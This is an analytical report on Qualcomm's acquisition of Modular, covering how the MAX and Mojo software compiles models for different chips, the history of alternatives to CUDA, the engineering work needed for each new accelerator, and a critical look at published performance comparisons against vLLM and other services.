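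Amazon also contributed code to PyTorch that makes several features less dependent on Nvidia's GPUs, as Wheatley noted. Qualcomm should benefit from this without paying for it. It would still need a compiler and fast kernels for its own accelerator, and connecting that accelerator to PyTorch would probably take a lot of work. Google needed more than a year for TorchTPU, even with Meta's help and an existing TPU compiler.

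AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, has made its software resemble CUDA. Its platform, ROCm, includes a language called HIP that is so similar to CUDA's that a tool can convert much CUDA code to HIP automatically. The AMD version of PyTorch keeps "cuda" in its commands, so many programs written for Nvidia GPUs run unchanged. PyTorch, Triton and vLLM all support AMD's data-center GPUs.

Converted code often needs more tuning, because CUDA kernels rely on details of Nvidia's chips. Nvidia's GPUs, for instance, run threads in groups of 32, while AMD's MI300 chips use groups of 64, so a kernel written for groups of 32 may waste half the AMD hardware or give wrong answers. Lattner made the same objection to CUDA translators in general. Intel's *oneAPI a viable alternative to CUDA lock in* dismisses HIP as "a slightly bigger walled garden", though Intel promotes its own alternative.

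In February 2025, Lattner wrote in *Democratizing AI Compute, Part 3* that ROCm and other alternatives existed "on paper" while CUDA remained dominant in practice. That was already a little unfair to AMD, and it looked more so in October 2025, when OpenAI agreed to deploy six gigawatts of AMD's GPUs over several years, starting with one gigawatt in the second half of 2026. But AMD also gave OpenAI the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares, around a tenth of the company, in stages that depended partly on those purchases. Software was probably only one reason for such generous terms, but the deal suggests that a strong rival with years of work on its software may have to offer much more than a competitive chip.

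### Amon's answer and Nvidia's advantages

At Qualcomm's investor day, Lou Miscioscia of Daiwa Capital Markets asked Amon about the obstacles to Modular, given Nvidia's progress in software. Amon replied that Nvidia wasn't the only option for inference, since other companies' chips were shipping too. He mentioned TPUs and said that Nvidia's protection in inference was "not as strong as it has been for training" (Qualcomm). He also said that many cloud customers now had to deal with "three or four or five different software stacks" and wanted something to hide those differences from developers.

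Amon named none of these customers, but his description is plausible. *TorchTPU* (Van Greunen, Basile and Ko, 2026), a presentation by engineers from Meta and Google, called mixed fleets of chips "the new standard". A cloud company with four kinds of accelerator may have to tune each important model four times, and a common software layer could save much of that work.

A customer with four software stacks can also be harder for Qualcomm to win. It has already done the work to reduce its dependence on Nvidia, so it needs Qualcomm's help less, and Qualcomm's accelerator would add a fifth stack unless the common layer supported it. Van Greunen and her colleagues also proposed PyTorch as that layer, so Modular has to compete with free software that developers already know, as well as with CUDA.

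Amon conceded that some customers would stay with CUDA. About two decades of use have given CUDA tested libraries and a large supply of trained engineers, so he was less convincing when he told another analyst that some existing platforms were old and that the incumbent's was about 20 years old. Nvidia's customers can use the same chips for training one month and inference the next, which lowers the risk of buying too many. They can also expect a new model to work on Nvidia's chips the day it is released.

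Nvidia has been improving the parts of its software that competitors criticize. In March 2025 it released Dynamo, an open-source program that spreads inference across many GPUs and works with vLLM and SGLang. Customers can therefore use open serving software and still have a reason to choose Nvidia's chips. In December 2025 it added CUDA Tile, which lets programmers write kernels that operate on blocks of data, much as Triton does, and leaves more hardware details to the compiler. This should reduce how much code customers have to rewrite for each new generation of Nvidia chips, which is one of the times they might switch to a rival.

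Amon also cited Nvidia's "acquisition" of Groq, a startup with its own kind of inference chip, as evidence that the market had room for different designs. Nvidia actually licensed Groq's technology and hired its leaders in December 2025. The deal suggests that Nvidia saw a need for something besides its GPUs for inference. It also shows that Nvidia can pay for a competing technology and connect it to software that customers already use.

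### Why OpenCL and SYCL did not displace CUDA

Others tried to make portable software for GPUs before Modular. Apple developed OpenCL in 2008, with Lattner as one of the lead engineers, and gave it to the Khronos Group, an industry body that maintains technical standards. Like CUDA, OpenCL let programmers write kernels in a language similar to C, but it was open to every chipmaker. Many adopted it, and it is still common on Android phones and in embedded devices.

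Lattner (2025), in *What about OpenCL and CUDA C++ alternatives?*, blamed OpenCL's failure in AI partly on the way competitors had to cooperate on it. The committee that oversaw OpenCL moved slowly, and its members didn't want to reveal new hardware features to rivals before their chips were on sale, so they added them later as private extensions. Apple had also provided a specification without a complete working version for everyone to share. Each chipmaker therefore built its own, and code that worked on one company's chips could fail or run slowly on another's.

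Nvidia and others then added special units for matrix multiplication to their AI chips, and OpenCL had no standard way to use them. Lattner estimated that, as a result, OpenCL often ran 5 to 10 times slower than CUDA or other chipmakers' own software. No likely discount could make up for that. If a rival's chip costs 20% less but runs at a fifth of the speed, the same work costs four times as much. Nvidia gave OpenCL only limited support and worked closely with the developers of PyTorch and TensorFlow, Google's earlier AI toolkit, to make both run best with CUDA.

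Lattner's emphasis on committees suits a company that sells an alternative under its own control. The Chip Letter, a newsletter about the history of the chip industry, suggests a simpler explanation, that the work may just be very hard. AMD's first efforts at general-purpose GPU software came before CUDA, so its later trouble can't be due to a failure to see the opportunity. Both explanations could be true, but the difficulty of the work is more worrying for Qualcomm because a better-run project would still face it.

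SYCL, a later Khronos standard, lets programmers write code for several kinds of chip in ordinary C++. Intel built its oneAPI platform around SYCL and promises "uncompromised performance" on different hardware, but oneAPI has gained little ground in generative AI. Fifteen months before he agreed to sell Modular to Qualcomm, Lattner argued that Intel had designed oneAPI for an earlier generation of GPU work and that AI had moved too fast for it to catch up. He was also skeptical of oneAPI because, in his view, Intel controlled it while competing with other chipmakers.

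Lattner concluded from these failures that a portable platform needs a working version that everybody can use, a clear leader, and frequent updates to keep up with AI research. In his view, it also has to run at top speed on Nvidia's chips, or developers will treat it as second best. Modular built its software on these principles, which is why it supports both Nvidia's GPUs and rival GPUs.

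## How does Modular's software run one model on different chips?

Modular's software keeps the description of a model separate from the code that runs it on a particular chip. MAX reads the description, which is the same for every chip, and matches each operation with a kernel. The Mojo compiler turns those kernels into instructions for the chip in the machine, and Modular Cloud spreads users' requests over many such machines. A customer can switch between supported chips without changing the model, but somebody first has to write a lot of code for each new kind of chip. Two weeks after the purchase closed, Modular's list of supported hardware still included no Qualcomm chips, although Modular has since reported running models on two Qualcomm accelerators.

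### From model to graph

Suppose a company wants to run Gemma 4, an open model from Google. The company downloads the weights, and MAX supplies a Python description of the model's structure. Before running the model's operations, MAX records them in a graph, a kind of flow chart in which each point is an operation and each line is a block of numbers that passes from one operation to the next.

Modular's *Graph overview* gives an example of a small model with three operations: multiplying the input by a matrix of weights, adding a number called a bias, and replacing every negative result with zero, which is called ReLU. PyTorch normally runs operations one at a time, which lets researchers look at every intermediate result, but a compiler that has the whole graph can plan memory use in advance and fuse several operations into one kernel.

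Fusion reduces memory traffic. If the multiplication produces a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of 2-byte numbers, the result takes up about 34 MB. With three separate kernels, the chip writes the matrix to memory after the multiplication, reads it back for the addition, writes it again, reads it for the ReLU and writes it a third time, which makes about 168 MB of traffic. A fused kernel finishes all three operations while each number is still in the chip's fastest memory and writes the matrix only once, so the traffic falls to about 34 MB.

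MAX can fuse operations because its matrix kernel accepts a small function and applies it to each result before storing the result. *MAX's JIT Graph Compiler*, by Modular engineer Boulala (2025), shows how MAX builds that function from an addition and a ReLU. MAX needs only a description of a kernel's inputs and outputs to fuse it, so it can fuse a customer's kernels in the same way as Modular's. An AI lab with hundreds of kernels would find that useful, though it would have to rewrite them in Mojo first.

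Modular ships its kernels as Mojo code, and MAX finishes compiling them when it compiles the model. By then, the target chip is known, and often the matrix sizes are too. Compiling takes time, so MAX saves the results for reuse.

### MLIR

MAX uses MLIR, the compiler framework that Lattner helped create at Google, to translate the model in several steps from the graph to the chip. LLVM, his earlier toolkit, has a single intermediate language, at about the level of the C programming language. At that level, a matrix multiplication is already a set of loops that fetch, multiply and add. A compiler can easily attach a ReLU to an operation labeled "multiply these matrices", but once only the loops are left, it has to work out which operation they came from. *MLIR* (Lattner, Amini and colleagues, 2020) calls attempts to recover such information "fragile".

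Their project began with problems that Google and others had with AI software. TensorFlow, for instance, relied on several compilers that had little in common, so users got poor error messages and unpredictable speeds, and engineers struggled to support new hardware. The developers of languages such as Swift, Rust and Julia had a related problem, because each team had to maintain its own intermediate language on top of LLVM's.

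MLIR (Multi-Level Intermediate Representation) is a toolkit for making intermediate languages, called dialects. It supplies what every dialect needs, such as code for reading programs and tracing errors back to their source, and engineers add the operations they want. A program can mix dialects, so a compiler can translate it in small steps and keep an operation whole for as long as that helps. Engineers building a compiler for a new accelerator can reuse the upper dialects and add the chip's special instructions at the lowest level.

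A Modular employee listed the stages in MAX in a post on the company's forum, *The difference between the rmo dialect and the mo dialect*. The last stage is a file format and doesn't use MLIR.

| Stage | What the model looks like |
|---|---|
| RMO | Operations in a form that is easy for people to write |
| MO | A small set of basic operations with strict rules about matrix sizes |
| MOGG | Kernels, with neighboring operations fused into them |
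| MGP | Steps for reserving memory and starting the kernels |
| MEF | A file that the machine can run |

In the MO version of the three-operation example that Boulala presented, a fourth operation stretches the single bias number to the size of the whole matrix so that the two can be added. Carried out literally, this would fill at least another 34 MB of memory with copies of one number. At the MOGG stage, MAX replaces the copies with an instruction to keep reading the same number, so the fused kernel never stores them.

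The kernels go through MLIR too. The Mojo compiler separates GPU code from CPU code and sends each to the part of LLVM that supports that chip, according to Modular's *Mojo GPU Compilation* (2025). For Nvidia's GPUs, the output is PTX, which Nvidia's software turns into the final instructions. So Modular can replace CUDA's language and libraries, but its customers still need Nvidia's driver to use those GPUs.

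MLIR is open source, and Modular isn't alone in building a compiler on it. *OpenXLA Delivers Flexibility for ML Apps* (BigDATAwire, 2023) describes another, IREE, a tool for running models on phones and other edge devices. If Modular has an advantage, it comes from its kernels and from having people who know how to build on MLIR.

### One Mojo file for several chips

Translating a kernel for another chip doesn't make it fast there. Mojo addresses this with compile-time parameters. A Mojo function takes ordinary arguments in parentheses, whose values can arrive while the program runs, and parameters in square brackets, whose values the compiler must know in advance.

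Lattner and Zhu (2025) give the example of a function that raises a number to a power. If the exponent is an ordinary argument, the program runs a loop and checks after each multiplication whether it has finished. If the exponent is a parameter with the value 3, the compiler can replace the loop with three multiplications. The compiler makes a separate version of the function for each exponent in the program, much as C++ does with templates.

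A parameter can also depend on the chip. In simplified form, a kernel might contain these lines:

```
comptime if is_nvidia_gpu():
    multiply[tile=128](a, b, result)
else:
    multiply[tile=64](a, b, result)
```

The word "comptime" tells the compiler to make the choice while it compiles the program. For an Nvidia GPU, it keeps the version with 128 and drops the other, so the choice takes no time when the program runs. Kernels can also look up facts about the chip, such as how many numbers fit in one of its registers, as Modular's *Mojo cheat sheet* shows.

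"One source file" is therefore a fair description, but the file may contain several implementations of the same operation, which Modular's engineers have to find. In a forum discussion of *MAX 26.1*, a Modular employee wrote that the company tunes its kernels ahead of time for particular chips and matrix sizes. As far as he knew, MAX did not search for the best version when it compiled a model.

*Mojo* (Godoy and Melnichenko, 2025), a study from outside Modular, tested the Mojo language's portability by running four kinds of scientific program written in it on Nvidia and AMD GPUs. The study found the language promising, with some gaps in speed, but described the programming as "still fairly low-level". A Python programmer can read Mojo quickly, but writing a fast kernel in it still requires knowledge of the chip.

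### Why the best tile size depends on the chip

The "tile" in the code above is the block of a matrix that a kernel works on at a time. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices produces 16.8 million results, each the sum of 4,096 products. A kernel that fetched both numbers from main memory for every product would read about 137 billion values.

A tiled kernel computes a square of T × T results at a time. It copies one T × T tile from each input into fast memory, uses every number in them T times and moves on to the next pair of tiles. For matrices with sides of length n:

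Squares of results: (n/T)²

Pairs of input tiles for each square: n/T

Values in each pair: 2T²

Total reads: (n/T)² × (n/T) × 2T² = 2n³/T

Doubling T halves the reads but quadruples the fast memory that the tiles take up. With 2-byte numbers, the two input tiles need 4T² bytes:

| Tile side (T) | Values read from main memory | Fast memory for two input tiles |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2.1 billion | 16 KB |
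| 128 | 1.1 billion | 64 KB |
| 512 | 0.27 billion | 1 MB |

AMD's MI300X has 64 KB of this memory per processing unit. Two 128-by-128 tiles would fill it, leaving the kernel no room to load the next pair while it multiplies the current one. Nvidia's H100 has up to 228 KB per unit, enough for three such pairs. Neither can hold 512-by-512 tiles. Qualcomm's accelerator card for large language models, the Cloud AI 100 Ultra, has up to 576 MB of on-chip memory and 64 cores, according to Qualcomm's *Cloud AI 100 Ultra*. That is about 9 MB per core, so 512-by-512 tiles would fit easily.

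The number of processing units also limits tile size. Tiles of 512 divide the results into only 64 squares, so more than half of an H100's 132 processing units would sit idle even if the tiles fit in memory. Each of the four chips on Qualcomm's card has 16 cores, so on a single chip each core would get four squares.

Real kernels are more complicated. They often use rectangular tiles, and a GPU's cache lets its units share some data, which reduces reads from main memory. But an engineer who moves a kernel to a new chip has to make this kind of choice again for each important operation. Mojo's parameters make it easy to try different values without writing a new kernel each time.

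### From a compiled model to Modular Cloud

Once MAX has compiled Gemma 4, the model can answer requests. MAX's serving software splits each user's question into tokens, groups the request with those of other users and runs the compiled graph to write the answers token by token. To avoid repeating work, the software keeps some intermediate results for all the earlier tokens in a key-value cache, or KV cache. This cache grows with the conversation and can take up a large part of the chip's memory.

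One copy of the model can serve only a limited number of people, so Modular Cloud runs copies on many machines and sends each request to one of them. Machines with AMD's GPUs run a different compiled version from machines with Nvidia's, but both accept requests in OpenAI's format, so applications written for OpenAI's models need few changes. In 2025, Modular used the name Mammoth for the software that managed many machines. By May 2026, *The Modular Platform* (Dakkak, 2026), written by Modular's chief scientist, presented Modular Cloud as the top layer instead.

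Customers can pay by the token for popular open models or reserve dedicated machines. The Chinese AI company MiniMax reserves machines for its M3 model, and Modular's *ModCon 2026* (2026), an announcement from the company's August conference, reports traffic of billions of tokens per minute. M3 can take in up to a million tokens at once and has an unusual method for selecting which of them to use. Modular had to describe the model in MAX, write special kernels for that method and tune the system for MiniMax's traffic. So a new model can require new kernels even on GPUs that Modular has supported for years.

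### Triton, XLA and vLLM

Each of these programs covers part of what Modular's platform does. Triton is a language for writing kernels, like Mojo, but its compiler makes more of the decisions about threads and memory, while a Mojo programmer can control them directly. XLA compiles whole graphs, like MAX, but generates much more of the kernel code automatically, whereas MAX joins together kernels that Modular's engineers write by hand. vLLM serves models, as MAX does, but relies on PyTorch and on kernels from many sources. Companies that distribute vLLM may need a separate package for each kind of chip, and Red Hat has one specifically for CUDA, while Modular offers a single package for Nvidia's GPUs, AMD's GPUs and CPUs. Boulala acknowledged that hand-written kernels, though fast and predictable, cover fewer operations and that the approach doesn't scale well. Compilers that generate kernels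 cover more operations, but those kernels are usually slower. MAX sits between the two, so Modular needs skilled people to write kernels for each new kind of chip.

### What each new chip still needs

In June, Qualcomm said that Modular's platform runs models on CPUs, GPUs, NPUs and custom chips "without re-writes for each accelerator". This is accurate for a customer who runs a supported model on a supported chip. Whoever adds a new kind of chip still has plenty to write. Reyes, Handa and colleagues (2026), in *Modular and Qualcomm*, described how engineers from the two companies did it for the Cloud AI 100 Ultra:

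| Part | What they could reuse | What they had to add |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The general descriptions of GPT-2 and Gemma 4 | A version of GPT-2 with more operations fused together |
| Code generation | The Mojo compiler and LLVM's support for Hexagon, Qualcomm's processor design | Access to the chip's matrix unit and its hardware for copying data |
| Memory and starting kernels | The interface that MAX uses for GPUs | A connection from that interface to Qualcomm's own software |
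| Kernels | General patterns for simple operations | Fast kernels for matrix multiplication and other demanding operations |
| Communication | Standard ways of splitting a model among chips | A connection to Qualcomm's library for passing data between chips |
| Serving | All of it | Nothing |

LLVM already supported Hexagon, which saved a lot of work. A startup with a completely new instruction set would have to write that support itself before Mojo could produce code for its chip.

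The kernels took much of the effort because the chip works so differently from a GPU. A GPU automatically keeps recently used data in its cache, but on Qualcomm's chip the programmer has to copy each tile into fast memory. The chip's matrix unit also needs its data in a special arrangement, and rearranging the data takes time. This is worthwhile when the chip is handling many tokens together, but when it is producing one token for one user, rearranging the data can take more time than the matrix unit saves. The engineers therefore wrote another kernel that uses the chip's vector unit and skips this step.

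The version of Gemma 4 with 31 billion weights takes up roughly 60 GB at 2 bytes per weight, but each chip on the card has only 32 GB of memory, so the engineers divided every layer among the four chips. The chips have to combine their partial results before the next layer can start. Qualcomm's communication library does this through the server's CPU, which adds a delay that Reyes and colleagues were still trying to reduce.

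They reported going from the first kernels for Gemma 4 to a working service in under six months. The same article also gives the time as "under a quarter", so six months is the safer figure. Qualcomm had owned Modular for only three weeks by then, so the two companies did most of this work before the purchase closed.

After that, adding models took much less work. Another version of Gemma 4 has 26 billion weights but uses only 3.8 billion of them for any one token. It needed one kernel to choose the weights and another to multiply by them, and the engineers had it running in a couple of days. Most of the work of supporting a chip is done at the start and can be reused for many models, so the approach appeals mainly for this reason to a company like Qualcomm, which plans several generations of accelerators.

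Modular had its software running on AMD's MI355X "in a matter of weeks", according to Modular's *MAX v25.6*, but it already supported other GPUs in that family. HTEC, an engineering services company, added support for Google's TPU in a few months with a few engineers and some help from Modular. This is encouraging because Modular didn't have to lead the work. Modular also reported a more than tenfold saving in engineering effort for its new accelerators, but didn't give the figures behind the comparison.

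If nobody has written a kernel that a model needs, MAX usually stops with an error when it compiles the model rather than falling back on a slower kernel. The employee who answered questions about MAX 26.1 said that users had asked for a gentler approach and that Modular would welcome one. Customers can also call the chipmaker's own libraries, such as Nvidia's cuBLAS, but that code won't run on other chips unless they supply an alternative.

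Reyes and colleagues use AI agents to tune kernels and move models to MAX. As agents improve, writing kernels for each chip should take engineers less work. But agents can do the same for Modular's competitors, and for customers who would rather convert their CUDA code directly to a rival's software than adopt a new platform.

### Which chips does Modular support?

Modular's official list of GPUs, in *Packages*, distinguishes those the company has tested for serving models from those it knows will work for development. The table combines that list, as of August 11, 2026, with what Modular announced at its conference a week later.

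| Hardware | Status |
|---|---|
| Nvidia GPUs | B200 tested for serving; H100, H200, A100 and many others compatible for development |
| AMD GPUs | MI300X, MI325X and MI355X tested for serving; MI250X and many Radeon GPUs compatible for development |
| Apple GPUs (M1 to M5) | Some models run; support still in development |
| CPUs | Intel and AMD processors from about 2013 onward, recent Arm server processors and Apple's chips |
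| Google TPU and Amazon Trainium | Support announced in August, with production use to follow |
| Qualcomm Cloud AI 100 Ultra | Not on the list; Gemma 4 runs on it |
| Qualcomm Dragonfly AI200 | Not on the list; GPT-2 runs on it |

The AI200 is part of Dragonfly, Qualcomm's new line of data-center products. Running GPT-2 on it is an early step, since GPT-2 is a small model from 2019. The version Modular used on the Cloud AI 100 Ultra has only 124 million weights. In August, Reyes and colleagues were still testing and tuning the rest of the software for the AI200.

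It is less clear whether customers could use the Cloud AI 100 Ultra through Modular Cloud. Reyes and colleagues wrote that it was already "serving tokens" there, but on the same day Modular said it would bring the Qualcomm, Google and Amazon chips into production over the coming months. Both statements can be true if the service was a demonstration. On October 22, Modular published the source code that connects MAX to CPUs and to Nvidia, AMD and Apple GPUs, and promised to release the code for Qualcomm's Dragonfly and Google's TPU in the following months.

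The bigger gap is in support for edge devices, which use nearly all of the chips Qualcomm sells. Neither the August list nor the accelerators Modular announced at the conference included the NPUs in Qualcomm's Snapdragon phone and PC processors. ServeTheHome's *Qualcomm Modular Open-Sourced at ModCon 2026* (2026) described Snapdragon computers as part of the company's vision. Most of those computers run Windows, and as of December 3, Mojo worked on Windows only through a layer that runs Linux programs, according to Modular's *System requirements*. Modular and Microsoft are working on a native version.

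## Is portable software as fast as software tuned for one chip?

Portable software is sometimes as fast as software tuned for one chip. MAX was slightly faster than vLLM in most published tests on Nvidia's GPUs, although one user measured it 40% slower. There is much less evidence for AMD's GPUs, and nobody appears to have published a comparison between MAX and Qualcomm's own software on a Qualcomm chip.

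The purchase depends on this because customers would switch to Qualcomm's chips to save money or power, and slow software uses up the saving. AMD's GPUs show how quickly that can happen. In July 2026, renting AMD's MI355X cost $4.71 an hour, 39.6% less than the $7.80 for Nvidia's B200, according to Signal65's *AMD Instinct MI355X vs NVIDIA HGX B200* (2026). With vLLM on both chips, the MI355X ran Kimi K2.6, a large open model, at 0.86 times the B200's speed:

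0.86 × $7.80 ÷ $4.71 ≈ 1.42 times as many tokens per dollar

If a customer's software then ran 30% slower on the AMD chip but no slower on Nvidia's, the ratio would fall to 1.00 and the customer would have no reason to switch. A chip that draws full power but runs at 70% of its possible speed also uses 43% more energy per token, which is a serious problem for a company that sells its chips on performance per watt.

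### Measuring performance portability

Performance portability is the share of top speed that a program keeps across a set of chips. To calculate it, divide the program's speed on each chip by the speed of the best code written for that chip, then take the harmonic mean of these efficiencies. For a program that reaches 90% on one chip and 60% on another:

2 ÷ (1/0.90 + 1/0.60) = 2 ÷ (1.11 + 1.67) = 0.72, or 72%

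The ordinary average would be 75%. The harmonic mean is lower because it reflects total running time. If the best code for each chip takes an hour, the portable program takes 1.11 hours on one and 1.67 on the other. The total is 2.78 hours instead of two, and two divided by 2.78 is 72%. A very bad result on one chip brings the score close to zero, and by convention the score is zero if the program doesn't run on one of the chips. Modular's software didn't run on Snapdragon's NPUs in August, so it would have scored zero on any set that included them.

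### Mojo on scientific programs

Godoy and Melnichenko compared their four Mojo programs with CUDA versions on Nvidia's H100 and HIP versions on AMD's MI300A. They didn't tune the Mojo code. They timed most of the programs at least 100 times. The stencil program updates every point in a three-dimensional grid from its neighbors, as in a simulation of spreading heat. BabelStream does simple arithmetic on very long lists. miniBUDE estimates how well a drug molecule binds to a protein, and Hartree–Fock approximates the behavior of electrons, here in groups of helium atoms.

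The percentages below are Mojo's speed relative to the chipmaker's language. The last column applies the harmonic mean to their results.

| Program | Main limit on speed | Nvidia H100 | AMD MI300A | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stencil, 64-bit numbers | Memory | 87% | 100% | 93% |
| BabelStream, adding scaled lists | Memory | 101% | 100% | 100% |
| BabelStream, dot product | Memory | 78% | 100% | 88% |
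| miniBUDE, better case | Arithmetic | 82% | 38% | 52% |
| miniBUDE, worse case | Arithmetic | 59% | 38% | 46% |
| Hartree–Fock, 256 atoms | Arithmetic and shared updates | 252% | 0.7% | 1.4% |

Mojo did well when memory limited speed. The dot product is the clearest case of portability itself reducing speed. The CUDA version chooses its block size based on the number of processing units on the Nvidia GPU, while Godoy and Melnichenko kept a compromise size that would work on both makers' chips and lost 22% of the speed on Nvidia's.

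The miniBUDE gap has a different cause, at least on the H100. Mojo had no equivalent of the "fast-math" option in CUDA and HIP, which trades some precision for speed. On the H100, Mojo was mostly slower than CUDA with the option and faster than CUDA without it. On AMD's GPU, Mojo was slower than HIP with or without the option, so the missing option doesn't fully explain the gap there.

The Hartree–Fock results are hard to interpret. In this program, many threads have to update the same numbers, one at a time. With 256 atoms, Mojo was 2.5 times as fast as CUDA on the H100 but 142 times slower than HIP on the MI300A. With 1,024 atoms, it was also slower than CUDA, by a factor of 56. Godoy and Melnichenko used an ordinary average instead of the harmonic mean, which gave the program a high score of 0.92, and they warned that the score could be misleading.

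None of the four programs is a language model, but the results still help in judging how language models might perform. To generate a token for a single user, a chip reads the model's weights from memory and does little arithmetic with each one, so the good results on memory-limited programs are encouraging for that task. Reading a long prompt or serving many users together takes far more arithmetic per weight, so those results are a weaker guide there. Mojo's support for AMD's MI300 chips was only a few months old at the time, and Modular has had a year to improve it since.

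### Where "up to 50% faster" comes from

At Qualcomm's investor day, Davis said that Modular was "up to 50% faster" at inference on other companies' hardware, and that "we have the numbers to prove it" (Qualcomm). The only footnote for the figure on his slide, in Qualcomm's *Investor Day 2026* (2026), reads "Artificial Analysis", the name of a firm that measures the speed, price and quality of AI models and the services that run them. Qualcomm did not specify a model, chip, competitor or date. SemiAccurate complained in *Qualcomm's 2026 Investor Day Has Hidden Goodies* (2026) that footnotes and disclosures were "woefully absent" from the event. That is fair for this slide but too harsh on the hardware slides, many of which explain their comparisons.

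The closest public match is Artificial Analysis' ranking of companies that offer Gemma 4 31B. The figures below are in tokens per second for 10,000-token prompts and date from around the end of September, three months after the investor day. They come from *Gemma 4 31B (Non-reasoning) APIプロバイダーのベンチマークと分析* (2026) and *Gemma 4 31B (Reasoning) APIプロバイダーのベンチマークと分析* (2026). With reasoning on, the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

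| Provider | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Modular | 290 | 296 |
| SambaNova | 205 | 488 |
| FriendliAI | 154 | 139 |

With reasoning off, Modular was 42% faster than SambaNova and 88% faster than FriendliAI. But with reasoning on, it was 39% slower than SambaNova, which designs its own chips. Qualcomm could have taken its "up to 50%" figure from a similar table in June, and that figure would describe only the best comparison. The speeds also change a good deal over time. In another snapshot by Artificial Analysis, Modular's two Gemma services ran at 217 and 228 tokens per second.

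A bigger problem is that these rankings compare whole services. Modular's Gemma service stores the model's weights in NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit number format. That shrinks them from roughly 60 GB to about 16 GB, so the chip reads much less for each token. Version 26.4, which Modular released six days before the investor day, added NVFP4 for Gemma 4. It also added speculative decoding, in which a quick method guesses several tokens ahead and the full model checks them in a single pass.

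Competitors use the same techniques. Baseten, another company that runs models for customers, credited its speed to a custom guessing model and a conversion to NVFP4, an Nvidia number format, in *How we built the fastest Kimi K2.5 on Artificial Analysis*. A lead that depends on an Nvidia format is weak evidence that Modular's software would be fast on a Qualcomm chip, although customers may not care why a service is fast.

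Speed also matters less if requests fail. In tests from the fall, Artificial Analysis found that 7.8% of requests to Modular's GLM-5.3 service and 4.4% of those to its MiniMax-M3.1-Flash service ended in an error, a rate limit or a timeout. Modular's DeepSeek V4.1 Flash service had no failures.

### MAX against vLLM

Tests that run MAX and vLLM on the same kind of chip come closer to isolating the effect of the software. Modular published one in *Day Zero Launch* (2026), when Google released Gemma 4. Two GPU rental companies have also run their own tests, Spheron in May 2026 and Vast.ai in *Modular MAX vs vLLM Performance Comparison on Vast.ai* (2025). A user posted a less favorable result on Modular's forum in *Inference performance issue*.

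| Tester | Model and chip | Workload | MAX compared with vLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular | Gemma 4, B200 | Not stated | 15% more tokens |
| Spheron | Llama 3.1 8B, H100 | 50 requests at once | About 16% more tokens |
| Vast.ai | Llama 3.1 8B, GPU not named | 5 prompts, one at a time | 18% more tokens |
| Forum user | Llama 3.1 8B, H100 | Default settings | 40% fewer tokens |

Modular's test used a development build of vLLM 0.18.2. In the test, MAX scored 95.9% on a set of math problems and vLLM scored 94.7%, so MAX didn't gain its speed by giving worse answers. Spheron recommends MAX for models that use all their weights for every token and serve many users at once. Most of the largest open models use only some of their weights for each token, so Spheron's result may not apply to them.

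The Vast.ai test is weak. Its script estimated the number of tokens by counting words, and it sent one request at a time, which few companies do on an expensive GPU. The median time to start an answer was almost identical for MAX and vLLM. MAX's average was half of vLLM's, 0.11 seconds compared with 0.22, but vLLM's average included one slow first request.

The forum user measured 800 tokens per second with MAX 25.6 and 1,324 with vLLM, and asked what had gone wrong. Someone pointed them to Modular's benchmarking guide and asked for the exact command. A bad setting could explain the gap, but many customers will start with default settings, and a company that finds new software 40% slower may not try it again.

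vLLM is also a fairly lenient baseline for this question, because it too runs on several makers' chips. A stricter test would compare MAX with Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM on Nvidia's GPUs and with ATOM, AMD's serving software, on AMD's. Signal65 used both of those, along with vLLM, in *AMD Instinct MI355X vs NVIDIA B200* (2026), but left out MAX. Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026), in *InferenceX v2*, presented a large benchmark that tests hundreds of chips continuously, and their title lists SGLang, vLLM and TensorRT-LLM. Modular does have one result against Nvidia-specific code. In Modular's *MAX 26.3 / Mojo 1.0.0b1*, it reported that some of its matrix kernels for Kimi K2.5 outperformed FlashInfer, a widely used kernel library, on the B200.

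Even a careful test can mislead if it covers only one setting. Grouping more users' requests produces more tokens in total but makes each user wait longer. SemiAnalysis found that, on recent Kimi models, the B200 produced three times as many tokens as the MI355X when each user received 38 tokens per second, but only 47% more when each received 67. MAX's 15% and 16% leads were each measured at one setting, and vLLM could be ahead at others.

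SemiAnalysis' results are also much worse for AMD than Signal65's. In its tests, the B200 was cheaper per token at both settings, partly because SemiAnalysis assumed a much smaller difference in the cost of the two chips. TensorWave, a cloud company that specializes in AMD's chips, supplied the MI355X GPUs for Signal65's tests. So the cheaper chip may not save money, even with well-tuned software.

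### AMD's GPUs and image generation

Modular's announcement "Fastest Performance for Gemma 4 on NVIDIA and AMD" gives accuracy figures for AMD chips but no speed figures. The best evidence on AMD would be a speed test of the same model on both makers' chips. Modular's figures for FLUX.2, an image generator, look like such a test at first.

As of March 2026, Modular said that it could make a 1,024 × 1,024 image in about one second, 4.1 times as fast as PyTorch with its built-in compiler. It put the cost at $0.00194 per image on the B200 and $0.00139 on the MI355X, a saving of 28%. It had assumed hourly prices of $7 and $5:

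$7 ÷ 3,600 seconds = $0.00194

$5 ÷ 3,600 seconds = $0.00139

Both results correspond to exactly one second per image, so the 28% is the difference in rental price. If the AMD chip does take one second, the comparison is sound and the software is impressively portable. But Modular's table lists a single speed for both chips. The 4.1-fold lead is also partly due to the baseline, since PyTorch's compiler has to handle almost any model, while Modular had tuned its software for this one. Modular called the images "virtually identical" and said users can adjust the quality tolerance, so approximation may also account for some of the speed.

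### Results from customers

According to Modular, Inworld, which sells computer-generated speech, got results about 70% faster with Modular than with "vanilla vLLM", meaning vLLM in its standard setup. The system produced the first two seconds of audio in 200 milliseconds, and Inworld's customers paid about 60% less. Modular's engineers help tune the systems of customers who reserve machines, so the comparison may be between an expert's setup and a default one, and much of the gain may come from the engineers rather than from the compiler.

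Hippocratic, whose AI talks with patients, switched to Modular because its earlier software couldn't meet its targets as it grew. Dakkak reported that average response time improved by 22% and that the time within which 99% of responses finish improved by 30%. The second figure matters in a conversation because people notice the occasional long pause. He didn't name the model, the chip or the earlier software. In both cases, customers with strict speed requirements chose Modular and got better results, but neither case shows how fast its software is on a second kind of chip.

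### What this means for Qualcomm's chips

Amon told investors that Modular had "achieved a lot of performance" on Nvidia and AMD hardware and on CPUs, and that this was how Qualcomm and Modular began working together (Qualcomm). Those results suggest that Modular's engineers can write fast kernels and that its compiler doesn't necessarily slow them down.

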